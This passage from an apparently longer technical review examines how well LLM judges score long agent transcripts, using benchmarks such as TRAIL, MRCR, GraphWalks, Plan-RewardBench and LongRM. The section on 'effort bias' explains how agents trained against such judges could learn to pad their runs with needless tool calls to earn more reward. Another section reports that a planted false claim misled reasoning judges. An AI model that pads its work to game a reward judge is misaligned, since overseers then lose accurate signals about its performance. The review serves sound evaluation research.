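Having a judge score individual steps had mixed results. In one set of tasks, adding the average step score to the reward raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Rewarding each step separately instead brought no consistent further gain across two models and three sets of tasks.

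### Expected effects: noise and padding

If a judge is less accurate on long runs, the reward should carry less information about them. The average difference in reward between a success and a failure is the share of successful runs that the judge passes minus the share of failed runs that it passes. Suppose a judge passes 86% of successes among short runs and 33% among long ones, roughly as in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, and 10% of failures at any length. The difference is 0.76 for short runs and 0.23 for long ones. Training would need at least ten times as many long attempts to measure the same difference as precisely.

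More attempts would not remove the bias. If one attempt at a task succeeds in 30 steps and another in 120, this judge will usually give the shorter one more credit. That may be welcome if the extra steps were wasteful, but not if the agent used them to check its work.

Other judges could push the agent the opposite way, toward longer runs. On Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that judges often marked down an efficient, direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls, a pattern the paper calls "effort bias". They warn that an agent could learn to pad its runs with irrelevant calls to earn a higher reward. They also expect judges that score one run at a time to give noisy rewards in training.

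Wang and colleagues observed the preference in the judges' errors, but the padding is a prediction because they did not train any agents. They don't report how often the preference appeared, and they saw it in very short conversations, so it isn't specific to long transcripts. Length also had no effect on the scores of coding runs in He's study, which is a further reason not to assume that every judge rewards padding.

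If a judge prefers transcripts with needless calls, GRPO can magnify that preference. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, and the judge gives 8 points to the four direct ones and 8.5 to the four with a needless call. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that half point into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts had failed and four had succeeded. *Long-MDR* leaves out this division so that small fluctuations in the judge's scores stay small. That would weaken the pressure towards padding but not reverse it. A penalty for repeated or unnecessary calls could reverse it.

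## Do longer context windows and reasoning models solve the problem?

A longer context window lets a judge take in more text, but the judge still has to find the evidence in that text and draw the right conclusion from it. If a judge never catches an error without the evidence,

recall = P(fits) × P(finds, if it fits) × P(judges correctly, if it finds).

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.65, recall is 49%, and an unlimited window with perfect search would raise it only to 65%. By late 2026, the leading models had windows of about a million tokens and did very well on tests of finding information in them. There is less evidence on whether they judge that information correctly, and it is less encouraging.

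### Does the transcript fit?

Most of the transcripts described so far would fit in a million tokens, but raw logs can be much longer. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people annotate the errors in 148 logs of agents that answered web questions from GAIA or fixed software bugs from SWE-bench. Measured with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, the GAIA logs averaged about 287,000 tokens and the coding logs about 617,000, and the longest log had 7.5 million.

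The GAIA logs are this long even though they average only about eight spans (recorded units of work, such as one model call or one tool call), or roughly 35,000 tokens per span. This is probably because the record of each model call includes its whole prompt, so the same early messages appear repeatedly. If so, a program that removes the copies could make many of these logs much shorter without losing any facts.

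In 2025, three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested gave no results for the coding logs because the logs were too long. In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. Their percentages work out to seven of the 31 coding logs still being too long for GPT-5.4, eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro and nine for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

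Agents can also keep working after they fill their context window. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. The full transcript of such a run is longer than the agent's window, so a judge built on the same model couldn't read it in one call.

### Finding one fact and combining several

A common test in 2026 of how well models find information in long text was MRCR v2 with eight "needles". A long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a specified one, such as the fifth.

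GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine facts from a long list of links between points in a network. "Parents" questions ask for every point that links directly to a given point. "BFS" questions, named after breadth-first search, ask which points are a certain number of links away from a given point, so the model has to follow one link to the next, much as in RULER's variable chains.

The table shows a selection of published scores at or near a million tokens.

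| Model | Reported | MRCR v2, eight needles | GraphWalks, Parents | GraphWalks, BFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March to mid-2026 | 76% | 72.0% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | – | – | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | – | 97.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 73.8% | – | – |
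| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | – | – |

The March figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the mid-2026 figures from CodingFleet. The June scores come from Agentpedia, which cites the system card Anthropic (2026) published with its new models. OpenAI reported the September scores itself.

Models quickly got better at finding information in long inputs. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. But newer models are not always better. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% on MRCR, less than half the score of Opus 4.6. Developers who update a judge should therefore test it again on long inputs.

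Combining facts was harder, at least in June. With inputs of the same kind and length, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% when it had to collect direct links and 79.4% when it had to follow them. Its score on the link-following task (BFS) was 91.1% with shorter inputs of 256,000 tokens, so length mattered too. MRCR is the only long-context test in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, so the table doesn't show how well that model combines facts. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

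### What these tests leave out

As in the older needle test, the prompts in both tests specify what to look for, whereas a judge reading the kettle run has no instruction to look for the line about clearance items. The facts in GraphWalks all have the same form, and no later line changes an earlier one the way the supervisor's note does. Neither test has an equivalent of a clean transcript, where the correct answer is that nothing went wrong.

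As a rough guide, if a judge found each of the four relevant passages in the kettle run 96.3% of the time, in line with GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score, it would find all four 86% of the time (0.963⁴). It would still have to reach the right verdict from them.

Results for models from mid-2026 suggest that this last part remains difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but in Im's test it passed 19 of the 53 customer-service runs in which the agent had handled the database wrongly. Those transcripts had at most about 9,000 tokens, so window size can't explain the misses, and trouble finding passages probably doesn't explain most of them. Claude Opus 5 missed a third of the wrong steps in Xia and colleagues' test.

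### TRAIL in 2025

In TRAIL, a judge has to find every error in a log, give the span where it occurred, and pick its type from a list of more than 20. The 148 logs contain 841 annotated errors, an average of 5.7 per log. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled the errors, and annotating and checking one log took nearly two hours.

The main measure is the joint score, which requires both the right span and the right type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the GAIA logs and 5.0% on the coding logs. Deshpande and colleagues summarise these scores as 11%, about the average of the two, which gives the 30 or so coding logs as much weight as the much larger GAIA set.

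Models scored lower on longer logs. The correlation between input length and score was −0.38 for finding the right span and −0.29 for the joint score. A judge with a long context window ought to catch "context handling failures", in which an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions, but nearly every model scored zero on them.

Models were sometimes much better at rating a log than at finding its errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall ratings of the coding logs correlated with human ratings at 0.82, though its joint score was 5%. The correlation is uncertain because there were so few logs, but a low joint score alone doesn't rule out a judge for a developer who only needs to rank runs. TRAIL is also a weak test of false alarms on clean runs, because only four of its logs have no annotated errors.

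### The best score since

The next table compares later results with those from 2025. The "location" columns count only the span.

| Judge | Year | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | Coding: location | Coding: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, whole log | 2025 | 53.5% | 9.2% | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log | 2025 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass, several stages | 2025 | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
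| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole log | 2026 | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole log | 2026 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 2026 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 2026 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

*AgentCompass* (2025) was the first clear improvement on a single call, though it gained almost nothing on the coding logs. The last row is the method of Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools. It uses separate calls to score each model call on whether it followed instructions and reasoned soundly, and each tool call on whether it did its job. Other calls assess the whole run, checking for instance whether the agent followed its plan or kept repeating itself. Another model then translates the findings into TRAIL's error types.

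In one run, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them. Neither the checks on single spans nor the checks on the whole run found all four of the run's errors. The single-span checks found the invented figures and a badly formed tool call. The whole-run checks found the invented figures, the poor search results and the agent's repeated failed attempts.

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method rather than the model's ability, since the same GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% when given the whole log and 61.6% with the other method. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the low whole-log scores probably don't measure judgement alone. They define the location score as the share of the judge's reported spans that contain an error. About 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the coding spans contain one, so a judge that picked spans at random should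 score higher than GPT-5.4 did with the whole log.

The judges may simply have given the wrong identifiers. TRAIL labels each span with a code of 16 letters and digits, which a judge reading the whole log has to copy exactly, while a program that checks one span at a time already has the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the coding logs fit this explanation. It scored 0.41 out of 1 for recognising the types of error and zero for their location. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the older GPT-4o came within two steps of the annotated error in 18% of TRAIL's traces but never named the exact step.

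Three other features of the test favour the span-by-span method:

- The location and joint scores count only the errors that a judge reports, so a judge loses nothing on them by missing an error.
- Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the annotated errors, and a judge can often recognise these from a single span.
- If each model call's record includes the whole prompt, a judge of one span may still have much of the history.

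The labels are also inconsistent. In one log, the agent repeated the same faulty call several times, and the annotators blamed the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in two others. A method may score high on such labels partly because it follows labeling conventions similar to the annotators'.

The problem does not appear to be specific to TRAIL, judging by a newer and larger benchmark. *CodeTracer* (2026) introduces CodeTraceBench, which has about 3,320 coding runs, including 1,060 that were checked more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, identified the erroneous steps with an F1 of 16.2% on its own. Its score fell from 17.7% on easy runs to 13.2% on hard ones, which also used more than twice as many tokens. On the coding runs in TrajErrBench, the somewhat newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 23.3%, even when Qi and colleagues also accepted the three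 steps before the critical one.

### Does a judge that reasons do better?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. The table lists the main comparisons of judges with more and less reasoning.

| Test | What changes | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, GAIA logs: right span | o3 at low or high effort | 33.1% | 53.5% |
| TRAIL, GAIA logs: joint score | o3 at low or high effort | 7.1% | 9.2% |
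| *Counsel*: wrong flags | GPT-OSS-120B at low or high effort | 41% | 16% |
| Plan-RewardBench: better run chosen | Two versions of Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| LiteTrajEval, τ-retail: failed runs flagged | Different models | 21 of 29 | 24 to 26 of 29 |

The first three rows give the clearest comparisons because they keep the model the same, and more reasoning gave better results in all three. But o3's joint score for locating and classifying errors was highest at medium effort, at 10.4%, so extra reasoning improved its ability to locate errors more consistently than it improved its joint score.

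The LiteTrajEval result is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks. Phan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v3.2 without reasoning and suggest that this is why it flagged the fewest failures. But the other judges were different models, and a gap of three to five runs could be chance. On the Magentic-One runs, DeepSeek-v3.2 flagged 42 of 44, as many as Gemini 3 Flash. It also matched 17 of the 31 marked τ-retail failures to within one step, the same number as DeepSeek-v4-flash, which flagged three more runs and wrote nine times as much output. The test included no clean runs, so the extra flags could also mean that the other judges flag runs more readily.

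On Plan-RewardBench, the similar averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows each judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Pairs | Tokens per run | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn planning, easy | 144 | 1,200 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| Single-turn planning, hard | 158 | 4,300 | 71.4 | 60.1 | 73.6 | 62.2 |
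| Multi-turn planning, easy | 109 | 3,400 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| Multi-turn planning, hard | 73 | 6,500 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 45.8 |
| Recovery from tool failures | 361 | 4,500 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | 1,700 | 65.7 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| No suitable tool | 275 | 1,400 | 59.8 | 67.4 | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of the seven | | | 69.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

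The thinking version of Qwen3 gained 13 points on harmful requests and lost 12 on easy single-turn planning. Length can't explain this pattern, because the loss was largest on the shortest runs and small on the longest.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5's score of 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning either. Kimi-K2-Thinking also scored below 50%, but DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 reached about 65%. GPT-5's score is consistent with guessing and clearly below the best judge's. Even a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.2%.

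The labels may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues had three models score each run and another model compare the two runs in every pair, then kept only the pairs where the comparison matched the scores. When two people compared a sample of the pairs, they agreed most often on harmful requests (a kappa of 0.86) and least often on planning (0.71). The thinking version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary one in the two groups where people agreed most and worse overall in the two where they agreed least. Some of strong judges' apparent mistakes on planning could therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels. The published kappa doesn't show whether they are, because it measures how often the two people agreed with each other, not with the labels.

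A study of shorter texts fits the same explanation. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning. On four sets of exam questions with definite answers, R1 averaged 83% and V3 64%. On four sets of human preferences, they averaged 70% and 71%. Reasoning did not always help with the exam questions either, since a smaller model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs averaged 55%, the same as the Llama model it came from.

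Reasoning did not protect the judges from misleading text. Adding a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer lowered R1's accuracy on one set from 73% to 37%, and V3's from 70% to 25%. The order of the answers also affected R1, which was right 60% of the time on the same set when the better answer came first and 85% when it came second.

These results suggest that the task and label quality explain more of the disagreement than length does. Reasoning helps most when a definite fact or rule decides the answer. None of the comparisons tests the same judge with and without reasoning on matched transcripts of different lengths, so they can't show whether reasoning slows the decline on long ones.

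### Training a judge on long inputs

Developers can also train a judge specifically for long inputs. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongRM* with reward models, which are trained to score or compare answers.

The Long-RewardBench benchmark gives a judge a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and short answers to compare. The judge must pick the better of two answers or rank up to four. The correct choices come from automatic measures suited to each task, such as word overlap with a reference summary.

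The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers make long examples from short ones:

1. They find the parts of a long text that matter for comparing the answers and set the rest aside.
2. A strong model judges the answers from the short version, where it is less likely to make a mistake.
3. They put the other parts back, keep the verdict as the label, and train the judge on the full text.

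The second stage teaches the judge to give verdicts that agree with its own explanations. Several existing reward models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The researchers treat the explanation that fits the consensus as good and the ones that conflict with it as bad, and the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[*a*(good) − *a*(bad)] − γ),

where *a* is the average log-probability per token that the judge gives to an explanation and its verdict, averaged over two bad examples. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and γ is the margin by which the good example should win. Both stages together take at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

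The table shows accuracy on pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65.4% | 48.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |

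Part of the large gains at 128,000 tokens comes from learning to give a verdict in the required format. Tang and colleagues found that untrained judges often failed to do this on long inputs. If Con-J had only learned to give a valid answer at random, its score would have risen from 0.8% to about 50%. The 24 points it gained beyond that are better evidence that it learned to judge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, so the longest examples were probably easier in other ways. Across the whole benchmark, including the rankings, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 43.9%, compared with 40.9% for Gemini and 37.5% for guessing. The training barely changed Con-J's accuracy on short texts, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a standard short test by 3.4 points.

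This method would need changes before it could train judges of agent transcripts. In Long-RewardBench the long text is background and the answers are short, whereas in an agent run the long text is the work to judge. The method also assumes that the parts set aside can't change the verdict. If the strong model judged the kettle run without the supervisor's note, it could mislabel a correct refund, and training on that label with the note put back would teach the judge to ignore the note.
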